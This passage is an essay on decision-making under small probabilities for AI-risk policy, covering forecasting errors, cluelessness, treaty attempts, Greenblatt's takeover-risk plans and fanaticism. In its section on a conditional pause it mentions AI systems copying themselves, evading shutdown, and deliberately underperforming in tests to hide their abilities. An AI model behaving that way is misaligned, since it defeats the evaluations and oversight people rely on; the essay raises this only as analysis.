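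Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this way of reaching a low number the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. After Trump passed four, the same reasoning would have given 25%, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who imagine the early steps succeeding don't raise their estimates for the later ones nearly enough. He thinks they also overlook alternative routes and give middling probabilities to almost anything, so a long enough list of steps can make any event look unlikely.

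Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages isn't itself the mistake. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had mocked, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. A participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes the opposite error, failing to multiply a chain of probabilities at all.

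Campaigners are prone to that opposite error. Suppose they estimate a 40% chance that a government will open talks and a 40% chance that talks will produce a treaty, and so put the chance of success at 16%. If a legislature then has a 70% chance of ratifying the treaty, and the rival has a 70% chance of obeying it, the true figure is 7.8%. Adding up routes can also inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten routes to an agreement, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance that at least one works, but only if they don't all depend on Beijing's willingness to agree.

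Harms accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of committing the multiple-stage fallacy when estimating the danger from AI. The blogger reached a 2.6% chance of catastrophe by multiplying five probabilities: 90% that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them misaligned, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that no near miss leads to a shutdown, and 80% that the AIs can then defeat humanity. The blogger says that each figure is conditional on the ones before. Harms replies that this is easier to say than to do, and shows that the method can produce alarming estimates just as easily. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds like a modest yearly risk, it has a 63% chance of dying out in that time.

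The 2.6% has a separate problem for anyone deciding whether to campaign for a shutdown, because it already includes a 60% chance of one. Without that step the product is 6.5%, which is the blogger's default risk if no shutdown would happen without the campaign. Using 2.6% as the default risk would understate the campaign's value, because that figure already counts the success the blogger expects from the campaign or something like it.

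### How well people judge small probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is easy to check for common events but very slow to check for rare ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens. That outcome has a 37% chance if the forecasts are right and a 13% chance if the true probability of each event is 2%, so a hundred questions provide only weak evidence about whether the forecaster is off by a factor of two.

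The largest test of forecasts about catastrophes began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 50 unrelated forecasts of 2.3% would have a 69% chance of seeing at least one come true. But forecasts about AI are closely related, so somebody who underestimates progress in mathematics is likely to underestimate the danger and the speed of a race as well.

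The same tournament asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Experts averaged 6% and superforecasters 1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the link between accuracy over a few years and views on distant catastrophes as something still to be tested, so we can't yet assume that the group with the better record on settled questions is also the better guide to extinction. The form of the question might matter too. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter wondered whether experts who give AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would have said 1 in 50,000, a thousandth of that, if the survey had asked for odds. If wording can change an answer that much, the answer deserves little trust. Another commenter expected asking for odds to have a smaller effect than first showing people examples of very unlikely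 events.

Forecasters have had far more practice with probabilities like the 5% to 20% chance of an AI agreement than with much smaller ones. The smaller figures, such as a campaign's claim to raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, are the least reliable. It helps to build them from larger probabilities that somebody can check, as Gelman and colleagues did when they used state polls to calculate the chance that a single vote would be decisive.

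### When even the sign is unknown

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, an agent can use the set of all probabilities that the evidence leaves open. If Weir's council can say only that the clerk's chance is between 8% and 15%, it should still send the clerk, since the whole range is above 6.7%. If the range is 5% to 15%, whether the council should send the clerk depends on which probability in the range it uses.

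In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) describes a more serious case, in which an agent can't tell whether an act would do more good than harm. She distinguishes it from a simpler worry about unforeseeable effects, like the car trip that might shift a storm. For example, helping an old lady across the road could delay passers-by a few seconds and change which children they conceive, and one of those children might start a war. But walking past her could also lead to a war, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, though the actual consequences almost never do.

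Giving out mosquito nets raises a harder problem. The nets save children from malaria, which affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial, but they aren't symmetrical, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves argues that inconclusive arguments on both sides are no reason to treat the two conclusions as equally probable.

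Attempts at coordination can have the same structure. Failed talks might leave behind contacts and inspection methods that make a later race safer, or they might convince a rival that the technology is worth racing for. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success and would cut the risk by 60 percentage points if it succeeded, while failure might lower the risk by as much as two points or raise it by as much as five. Not counting the resources it uses, the attempt's expected effect then ranges from a 4.9-point reduction in risk to a 1.75-point increase.

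Greaves considers three rules for an agent in this position. A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the agent may make the attempt or not. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any of them, which rules out both making the attempt and not making it. On a third, supervaluational rule, there is no fact about whether either act is permitted. Greaves finds this third rule the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable, though it is the least helpful to someone who has to make one.

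One reply is that rational agents have precise probabilities and should act on them. Greaves allows that this may be correct. She also notes that decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children involve conflicting arguments of the same kind, and most people manage to make them. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, which discusses Mogensen's extension of Greaves's argument, adds that similar reasoning would apply to self-interest, yet nobody concludes that they might as well walk into traffic. The comparison shows that people can know what to do despite some uncertainty about distant effects. It is less reassuring about treaties, because people have much better evidence about the dangers of traffic than about the effects of treaties.

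*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* explains cluelessness while keeping precise probabilities. The agent has a best estimate but expects it to change after an hour, a week or a decade of further thought. Forecasts about AI have changed in this way. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one forecaster's median date for artificial general intelligence moves from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 the following April, 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because of corrections to the forecaster's models. Such a fragile estimate can still guide an agent who must choose now, but an agent who can wait has a reason to investigate before acting.

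### Finding the figure that matters

Investigating an estimate is most useful when an error in it could reverse the decision. To find such estimates, an agent can change one figure at a time until the attempt only breaks even. The table shows these break-even values for an attempt with a 10% chance of success, the illustrative risks for Plan A and a cost of 1% of V.

| Quantity | Estimate | Value that reverses the verdict |
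|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | Below 1.7% |
| Default and failure risk, if equal | 75% | Below 25% |
| Residual risk (r1) | 15% | Above 65% |
| Failure risk (rF) alone | 75% | Above 80.6% |
| Cost as a share of V | 1% | Above 6% |

The attempt would still be worthwhile if the estimated chance of success were five times too high. But if failure raised the risk of catastrophe by even six percentage points more than estimated, the verdict would reverse, so further research should focus on what failed talks would do. Smaller errors in both estimates can also reverse the verdict together. For example, if the chance of success is really 5%, a failure that adds 2.1 percentage points of risk is enough.

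The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose Weir's council thinks the clerk's chance is equally likely to be 18%, because the neighbours are worried, or 2%, because they aren't. Sending the clerk is worth 1.7 if they are worried and −0.7 if they aren't, which averages 0.5, as before. If a merchant could tell the council which is true, the council would send the clerk only if the neighbours were worried, and could expect 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85. The merchant's knowledge is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, about a third of the cost of the clerk's year. If the two possible chances were 9% and 11%, that knowledge would be worth nothing, because the council would send the clerk either way.

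Less reliable information is worth less. If the merchant is right 80% of the time, good news raises the clerk's chance of success to 14.8% and makes the journey worth 1.22. Bad news lowers the chance to 5.2%, so the clerk stays at home. Averaged over both cases, the council can expect 0.61, which is 0.11 more than it could expect without the merchant's opinion.

A council with no merchant can learn the neighbours' mood by starting the attempt. Suppose the clerk could discover it in the first three months, for a quarter of the cost, and come home if it was bad. This staged plan is worth 0.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.725, compared with 0.5 for committing to the full year. If the year cost 2 instead of 1, committing to it would lose 0.5 on average, but the staged plan would gain 0.1. So an attempt that would be a mistake as a single commitment can be worthwhile in stages. A government could sound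 out its rival in private before making a public offer, and Scher and colleagues' staged treaty starts with transparency, well before anyone has to halt anything.

Proceeding in stages helps only if the agent can stop without doing much damage and will actually stop. A government that has announced a summit can't withdraw as quietly as one that has only sent an envoy. Waiting for more information also does harm if the rival keeps building or if the alarm that made talks possible fades.

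Staged plans are also easy to overvalue. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler's problem recurs at every branch of a decision tree. At each branch the planner expects to take whichever option looks better, and treats its estimated value as its true value. A council that treated the 80% reliable merchant as infallible would value its plan at 0.85 when it was worth 0.61. It would still be right to listen to the merchant, but it might give up as much as 0.35 for advice worth 0.11.

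## Failed attempts and other uses of the same effort

Even if every other estimate favors attempting Plan A, the attempt would be a mistake if failure raised the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points. Sometimes a failed attempt has no lasting effect, as when a rival politely turns an envoy away. But the people who tried may also have slowed themselves down, frightened a rival or used up goodwill they would need later.

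### What failure can leave behind

The most familiar harm from a failed attempt is to the companies that were careful. A company that stops training while it lobbies for a treaty loses ground to companies that worry less about safety, and if no treaty comes, one of those companies may end up in the lead. Campaigners can accidentally do the same harm. Protests do more damage to companies that care about their reputations, so public pressure may mostly slow the safest developers.

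A conditional commitment avoids most of this, because nobody stops unless the others do too. Campaigners can also ask for laws that bind every company in a country. The danger from foreign rivals remains, but a country with a clear lead can tolerate it for some months, as in Gan's model.

A pause could also make a later intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares Plan A to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable structures to study the fire, because the plan holds back software while the world keeps making chips. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would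 otherwise have taken a year would take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

This danger is part of the residual risk (r1). Suppose an agreement would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe if it held and a 40% risk if it collapsed. If the default risk is 10%, the agreement is worth having only if its chance of collapse is below 21%. If the default risk is instead 75%, and the agreement would leave 15% if it held and 90% if it collapsed, it is worth having as long as its chance of collapse is below 80%. Forethought makes the same point with a default risk of 99%, where a faster explosion can hardly make things worse.

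Plan A's safeguard is for each side to destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. Forethought doubts that either would. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace as long as neither side fires, but this plan would require the injured side to fire, knowing that it would lose its own data centres too. China would have particular reason to hesitate, because under the plan it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides were reduced to the chips they hold in reserve. To stop the side that cheated from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

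Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this plan went badly, whereas they would be reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But software is easier for secret projects to steal than data centres are, and Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

One reply is that speed isn't the only source of danger. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter explains that the team behind the plan expects the treaty to fall apart eventually and values the slowdown for the safety research done in the meantime. If ten years of research cut the risk from a very fast race from 90% to 60%, the risk would be lower than the default of 75% even if the treaty collapsed.

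### Alarm, bad laws and lost credibility

Anyone who warns that superintelligence could dominate the world also tells ambitious people that it is worth building. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI. A government that calls for a worldwide halt may likewise convince its rival that it would gain enormously from building superintelligence.

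A failed attempt could also turn into something more hostile. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes how Plan B begins. An American president invites other nations into a coalition and declares that those who refuse will become adversaries. Other countries ask how they can check American compliance and get no good answer, and the rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run Plan B might gain more time than a slowdown by one company, but warns that a government could easily continue the sabotage after abandoning the slowdown.

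These dangers depend a good deal on how a government makes its offer. If it opens its own data centres to inspection, its rival has less reason to suspect a trick, and a private approach is less likely to start a public contest. The alarm itself is less of a worry than in 2015, since both governments now know that companies are trying to build superintelligence.

Domestic rules can go wrong too. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), an advocate of a pause interviews antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, and comes away more wary of pausing. antra expects that the threat of regulation would scatter research onto untracked chips, and that no government could control training for more than three or four years. This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a project using untracked chips would need over a decade to become a decisive threat. The two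 sides disagree partly about how much computing power a clever developer needs, which nobody has settled.

antra also argues that politicians write bad laws when frightened. Suppose an incident gives good regulation a 50% chance, and that the alternative is regulation that permanently damages the prospects for safe AI. antra asks who would rationally take that bet, and answers that they would have to be very pessimistic about the default path. The arithmetic supports this in the extreme case. If good rules removed all the danger and bad rules made catastrophe certain, the bet would leave a 50% risk, so it would be worth taking only if the default risk were above 50%. Real laws are less decisive in both directions, and legislatures can amend them. What matters then is whether good rules would help more than bad ones would hurt.

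Part of the disagreement is about values. antra has a favorable view of some futures in which people have lost power but life and many kinds of mind survive. Someone who doesn't count those futures as catastrophes will estimate a lower risk of catastrophe without an agreement, and so will see less to gain from one.

Lost credibility is harder to measure. Officials who have seen one campaign fail may refuse to meet with the next. In the earlier example, a crisis has a 30% chance of occurring and an agreement has a 40% chance of following it, so campaigners who wait for the crisis have a 12% chance overall. If they also push now, with a 3% chance of success, their overall chance rises to 14.6%, provided an early failure does no damage. The early push is therefore worthwhile unless its failure would lower the later 40% to below about 31%.

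A failed attempt might instead raise the chance of a later agreement, if it leaves officials with a plan ready for a crisis. Much of the preparation is useful even without a treaty. In September the AI Futures Project recommended tracking chips, hiring more AI experts into government, making companies more transparent and researching ways to verify an agreement. Hamamoto reports that it also wants the United States to enforce its existing export controls. None of this needs Beijing's consent, though the export controls might make Beijing less willing to talk.

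Partial gains like these can outweigh the harms. If half of all failed attempts raised the risk by two points, and a quarter produced a chip register that lowered it by five, failed attempts would lower the risk by a quarter of a point on average.

### A pause with a trigger

Negotiators can also limit the harm by asking instead for a conditional pause, which takes effect only when an AI system shows some dangerous ability in testing, such as copying itself to other computers and evading attempts to shut it down. A treaty could combine this with conditional commitments, which depend on what the other parties do.

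Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. If it is, the chance of catastrophe is 50% without a pause and 10% with one. A pause therefore lowers the overall risk from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that the delay would reduce the value of survival by a tenth. An immediate pause would then avert eight points of risk but lose the equivalent of 9.8 points through delay, so it isn't worthwhile.

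If tests catch 90% of dangerous systems and raise false alarms about 10% of safe ones, a conditional pause would avert 7.2 points of risk. The expected loss from delay would be only 2.4 points, because the pause would usually never begin. The trigger therefore makes a bad agreement worth making. It should also raise the chance of success, since a government can more easily agree to stop something dangerous in future than to give up something it is already doing. If the pause begins, researchers will also have more capable systems to study.

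The estimates hold only if the tests give warning in time. Treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would have to agree on the tests and inspections long before any system failed a test. Companies might also train their systems to pass, or a capable system might deliberately do badly to hide its abilities. Pausing immediately avoids these problems and is easier to explain. Someone who thinks the next system is probably dangerous, or that no test would reveal the danger, has good reason to prefer an immediate pause.

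### When the most optimistic person decides

Some attempts happen if even one group goes ahead. For example, five organisations might each find a way to make an AI system do something terrifying, and consider publishing the demonstration in the hope of shocking governments into talks. Suppose publishing would do more harm than good, because it would help criminals and start a partisan fight. The organisations' estimates of the value of publishing follow a bell curve centred on the true value. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each organisation has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. With 20 organisations, that chance rises to 97%.

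When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, even if all of them mean well and most judge correctly. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that a single plan goes ahead because of the highest of many agents' estimates.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that agents in this position lean towards what the group as a whole would do. They can talk before acting, or let a majority decide. An agent who can't consult the others can still ask what it should conclude from being the only one willing to act. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and each organisation judges such plans correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If one organisation likes the plan but four others have studied it and declined, the chance that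 the plan is good is only about 1.5%.

The inference fails if the others never considered the plan, or if they thought it was good but hoped somebody else would pay for it. The curse also doesn't apply to signing a treaty, since one government can't sign for all. The most pessimistic government decides the outcome, so a good treaty may fail because one necessary party misjudges it.

A single developer, on the other hand, can endanger everyone by building a dangerous AI system. If ten companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system was safe to complete, there would be a 65% chance that at least one went ahead. So the curse is a reason for campaigners to consult each other before doing anything drastic, and a reason to want an agreement that stops the most confident company from deciding for the rest.

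### Greenblatt's five plans

Campaigners who don't seek an agreement will usually work on something else, so the cost, c, should include the risk reduction that the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere. If an agreement would cut the risk by 60 percentage points and failure is harmless, an attempt that gives up three points of risk reduction elsewhere needs at least a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile.

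In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted the possible projects by how much political will they assume. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| Plan | Political will | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled advance |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years of concentrated safety work |
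| C | The leading company will spend its lead on safety | Two to nine months, then a hurried handover of the work to AIs |
| D | Little support beyond a small team inside the company | A limited share of computing power for reducing the danger |
| E | Almost none | Hardly any safety work, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Greenblatt still concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. A much safer plan can still be a poor use of effort if it will probably never happen.

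The AI Futures Project used similar letters in its 2026 scenario, which Greenblatt co-wrote. Hamamoto gives the figures from the project's comparison of the plans. The takeover risks below are co-author Eli Lifland's central estimates for an attempt starting in early 2029. The odds are the range across five authors.

| Plan | Risk of takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
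| B: sabotage of China's programme | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 75% | 25–50% |

All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Their range for Plan A is a little lower than the 5% to 20% Kokotajlo gave in his interview. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

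### One more unit of effort

There are two ways to reduce the overall risk. A safety researcher can make a plan less dangerous if it happens, which lowers the overall risk by the plan's probability times the cut in its risk. A campaigner can make a better plan more likely, which lowers the overall risk by the increase in that plan's probability times the difference in risk between it and the plan it replaces.

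Each plan's probability here is the middle of its range. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of effort, perhaps 20 people for a year, could either remove a hundredth of the remaining risk under a single plan or move one percentage point of probability from Plan D to a better plan.

| Use of the effort | Calculation | Risk averted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research for Plan D | 37.5% × 0.75 points | 0.28 points |
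| Safety research for Plan C | 15% × 0.60 points | 0.09 points |
| Safety research for Plan A | 9% × 0.28 points | 0.03 points |
| Campaigning that moves 1% from D to C+ | 1% × 20 points | 0.20 points |
| Campaigning that moves 1% from D to A | 1% × 47 points | 0.47 points |

Research useful only under Plan D averts eleven times as much risk as research useful only under Plan A, because Plan D is more likely and leaves more risk to remove. This is the strength of Greenblatt's case. But a campaign for Plan A would avert as much risk as the Plan D research if it moved 0.6 percentage points of probability to Plan A, and more if it moved a whole point. A campaign that moved 0.1 points, like the one considered earlier, would avert only a sixth as much.

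So the choice depends on who is doing the work and how much a unit of effort can accomplish, which the tables of risks and odds don't show. A machine-learning engineer at a leading company may be able to remove a hundredth of the risk under Plan D but have no influence in Washington, while a former diplomat may be in the opposite position.

Some work helps under several plans. A technique that removed a hundredth of the risk under each of the five would avert about 0.54 points, slightly more than the successful campaign for Plan A. Returns also fall as more people join. If a tenth research team would remove only a tenth as much risk as the first, it should probably do something else, even if the first team was right to do research.

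### The case for aiming higher

People who favour the ambitious agreement object that this approach treats political will as fixed, when campaigners can change it. By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. That is only 7% of members, and discussing a danger falls far short of ratifying a treaty. But persuading officials who have never heard the argument may be easier than solving the tenth team's research problem.

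A campaign for Plan A can also reduce risk even if it falls short. Suppose it moves 0.4 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A and one point to domestic regulation (C+). It then averts 0.19 + 0.20 = 0.39 points of risk, more than the research for Plan D. Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten, describing Plan A as a floor against which people can judge politicians' proposals. But if the campaign ended in sabotage without a slowdown, the result could be worse than Plan D.

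In 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the takeover risk under Plan A, the ambitious plan, from 7% to about 19%, because the earlier figure assumed that governments would carry out the plan almost perfectly. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A therefore lowers the estimated risk by 26 percentage points instead of 38. That is still a large reduction, but a campaign now has to raise the chance of Plan A by about 1.5 times as much to do the same good.

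Someone who thinks Plan A is itself too dangerous should aim for a more ambitious plan, such as Plan S, an indefinite halt. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but prefers Plan A because it thinks a halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. The choice between them depends on how long a deal between the United States and China could last and how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

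### Playing to one's outs

A card player's "outs" are the cards left in the deck that could still win a losing game. The player should make the move that wins if one of those cards is drawn, because every other move loses anyway. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends this attitude to people who think humanity is very likely doomed.

The reasoning agrees with expected utility if every available act leads to the same result when the game is no longer winnable. Those futures then cancel out of the comparison, and the difference in expected utility between two acts is w times their difference in the winnable futures, where w is the probability that the game is still winnable. The player still needs w to decide how much to sacrifice for the better act.

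The condition fails if the act can do harm in the other futures. Suppose a rival would consider an agreement in one future out of ten, and in that future an offer would cut the risk by 60 percentage points. A government that thought only about that future would make the offer. But if the offer alarmed the rival in the other nine futures and raised the risk by seven points in each, it would raise the average risk by 0.90 × 7 − 0.10 × 60 = 0.3 points.

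This reasoning also fails when different plans need different assumptions to be true. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of working if an assumption with a 5% probability is true, and another has a 30% chance if an assumption with a 20% probability is true. Someone who takes each plan's assumption as given will choose the first, even though its overall chance of working is 4% and the second's is 6%. Card players rarely make this mistake because the plays they compare depend on the same deck.

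The choice of lucky future also affects what to prepare. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the commenter who recommended playing to one's outs thinks Plan A would waste a sudden burst of political will, because it lets researchers keep publishing discoveries that might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. A member of the project replies that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers, but is open to stricter rules if there is political will for them. Another commenter asks what would keep the deal stable if both governments secretly knew how to build superintelligence cheaply. Each could then run it without the other knowing, so preparing for a lucky future still requires asking what people would do in it.

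### Dignity and log odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a harsher warning in "Death with Dignity", an essay he published on April Fools' Day in 2022. He wrote, seriously, that humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero. He thinks people who adopt one convenient assumption, on the grounds that otherwise "we're all dead anyways", will soon adopt another. Five independent assumptions with a 30% probability each have only a 0.24% chance of all being true, so a person who accepts all five is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He adds that such plans are usually harmful, because the people who make them dismiss objections and draw effort away from better work.

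He proposes that people aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measures by the log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is s, the log odds in bits are

log₂[s / (1 − s)].

Each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one bit, so raising the chance from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%.

*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains the proposal as a response to human psychology. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the highest chance. Changing this tendency would be ideal but is very hard, so the proposal offers bits of dignity, which people can earn even if everyone dies. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, the goal of raising humanity's log odds of survival, but its author finds talk of dying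 demotivating and doubts that it would help people reach that goal.

For someone choosing how to use a fixed amount of effort, the probability of survival and its log odds rank the options the same way. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the act that earns the most dignity is also the one most likely to save humanity. This requires averaging the probability over all possible outcomes before taking the logarithm. Suppose survival has a 1% chance, and a risky project is equally likely to change this to 5% or to 0.1%. The project raises the average chance to 2.55%, so it is worth doing if it has no other downside. But someone who averaged the log odds of the two results would see a loss of about half a bit and reject it.

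The measures also differ when an agent has to decide how much to give up. One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. It adds about one point to a 1% chance, and about a thousandth of a point to a 0.001% chance. If effort means giving up other things, maximizing expected utility means making much more effort in the first case. Yudkowsky's account of his life fits this. He says he fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he now allows himself to try a little less hard.

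## Very small probabilities and rules other than expected utility

Yudkowsky kept trying when he thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. One reader objected that he had fallen for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Yudkowsky had named in 2007.

In Bostrom's version of the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with twice the money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger answers that he can make up for any amount of doubt by promising a large enough reward, and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal sees one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger can deliver, the offer is worth an average of 1,000 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

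### How small is too small

Yudkowsky has said he regrets inventing the name "Pascal's mugging", because people now apply it to any appeal to high stakes, even when the probability isn't low. His narrower worry was that a short sentence can describe a payoff so vast that no ordinary degree of doubt offsets it. He would give a stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having magical powers, so an offer of 10¹⁸ days of life wouldn't tempt him. The mugger would have to promise something like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody trying to prevent a real catastrophe is weighing stakes that large.

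He also distinguishes a small contribution to a large effort from a hopeless project. One more dollar nearly always has a tiny chance of changing the result, but that is no objection if the effort as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. The appeal for support becomes a mugging when the whole effort has a tiny chance and its supporters use the size of the payoff to end the discussion. By that standard, an agreement with a 5% chance of success isn't a mugging.

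Gregory Lewis points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that people routinely guard against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for them before every take-off. The chance that a planet-killing asteroid will hit Earth is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and astronomers have been searching for such asteroids for decades. Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more just for being small. A smaller chance still counts for proportionally less, and he leaves open whether something different applies at one in 10⁶⁰.

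*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is sensible but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10, which is more than enough to justify fastening a seat belt but not giving up a career.

In the discussion of Gregory Lewis's post, one commenter argues that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. The 1 in 60 million chance that a vote decides an election comes from polls and a model of how elections work, whereas the probability assigned to the mugger's claim is made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter asks whether the same reasoning would equally support the opposite act. Pascal has no more reason to believe in this mugger than in an unseen one who will reward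 him for keeping his wallet. A third suggests watching how an estimate changes under scrutiny. If each minute of argument cuts it by a factor of ten, it makes little sense to stop after two minutes and multiply the remaining probability by the stakes.

A campaign for a treaty passes the second test if its organisers have some reason to think talks would do more good than harm. The first test is harder to pass, because no poll or model gives the chance that one campaign will change a government's mind.

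### The argument for fanaticism

Refusing every mugger on principle is harder than it looks. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can save one person from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. A donor who maximises expected value should fund it, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the alternative is saving a billion people from malaria.

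Fanaticism is the view that any certain good is worse than some sufficiently large good at an arbitrarily small probability. The payoff doesn't have to be infinite, and the main argument for the view doesn't assume expected utility theory. It has three premises:

1. A slightly lower probability is worth accepting if the payoff grows enough. For example, a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives is better than saving one life for certain.
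2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Enough trades of this kind will bring the probability below any positive number, however small.

It follows that some enormous payoff with a tiny probability is better than the certain good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives a hundred years and works 99.8% of the time, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. After about 27,600 swaps, the chance that the ticket works is one in a trillion. The person makes 50,000 swaps, which leaves a chance of less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

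The third premise is arithmetic, so an opponent of fanaticism must reject one of the others. Rejecting the second means preferring each new ticket to the one before while still preferring the first ticket to the last. Rejecting the first means that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and the fanatic's view recklessness. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a similar result from three other principles. One is that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, another is a minimal rule for cases where one option is better than another whatever happens, and the last is that for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one.

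Wilkinson gives little weight to the objection that fanaticism is absurd, because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This shows that people handle small probabilities badly, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong about one in 10¹⁰⁰.

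The philosopher Bradley Monton gives a more substantial reply, which is that each person lives only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repeated gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win when the chance is minute. Wilkinson answers that many people are making moral decisions, so the world as a whole could win some of these gambles. That depends on how small the chance is. If ten billion people each took a different one-in-10²⁰ gamble every day for a million years, the chance that any of them ever won would be only about 4%.

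Fanaticism has its own theoretical problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under some mild further assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Such an agent might give up a treaty certain to save civilisation for a tiny chance of eternal life. Recklessness also allows gambles that are better than each of their possible outcomes, so whatever the agent won, it would want to trade the winnings for another such gamble.

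### A ceiling on value

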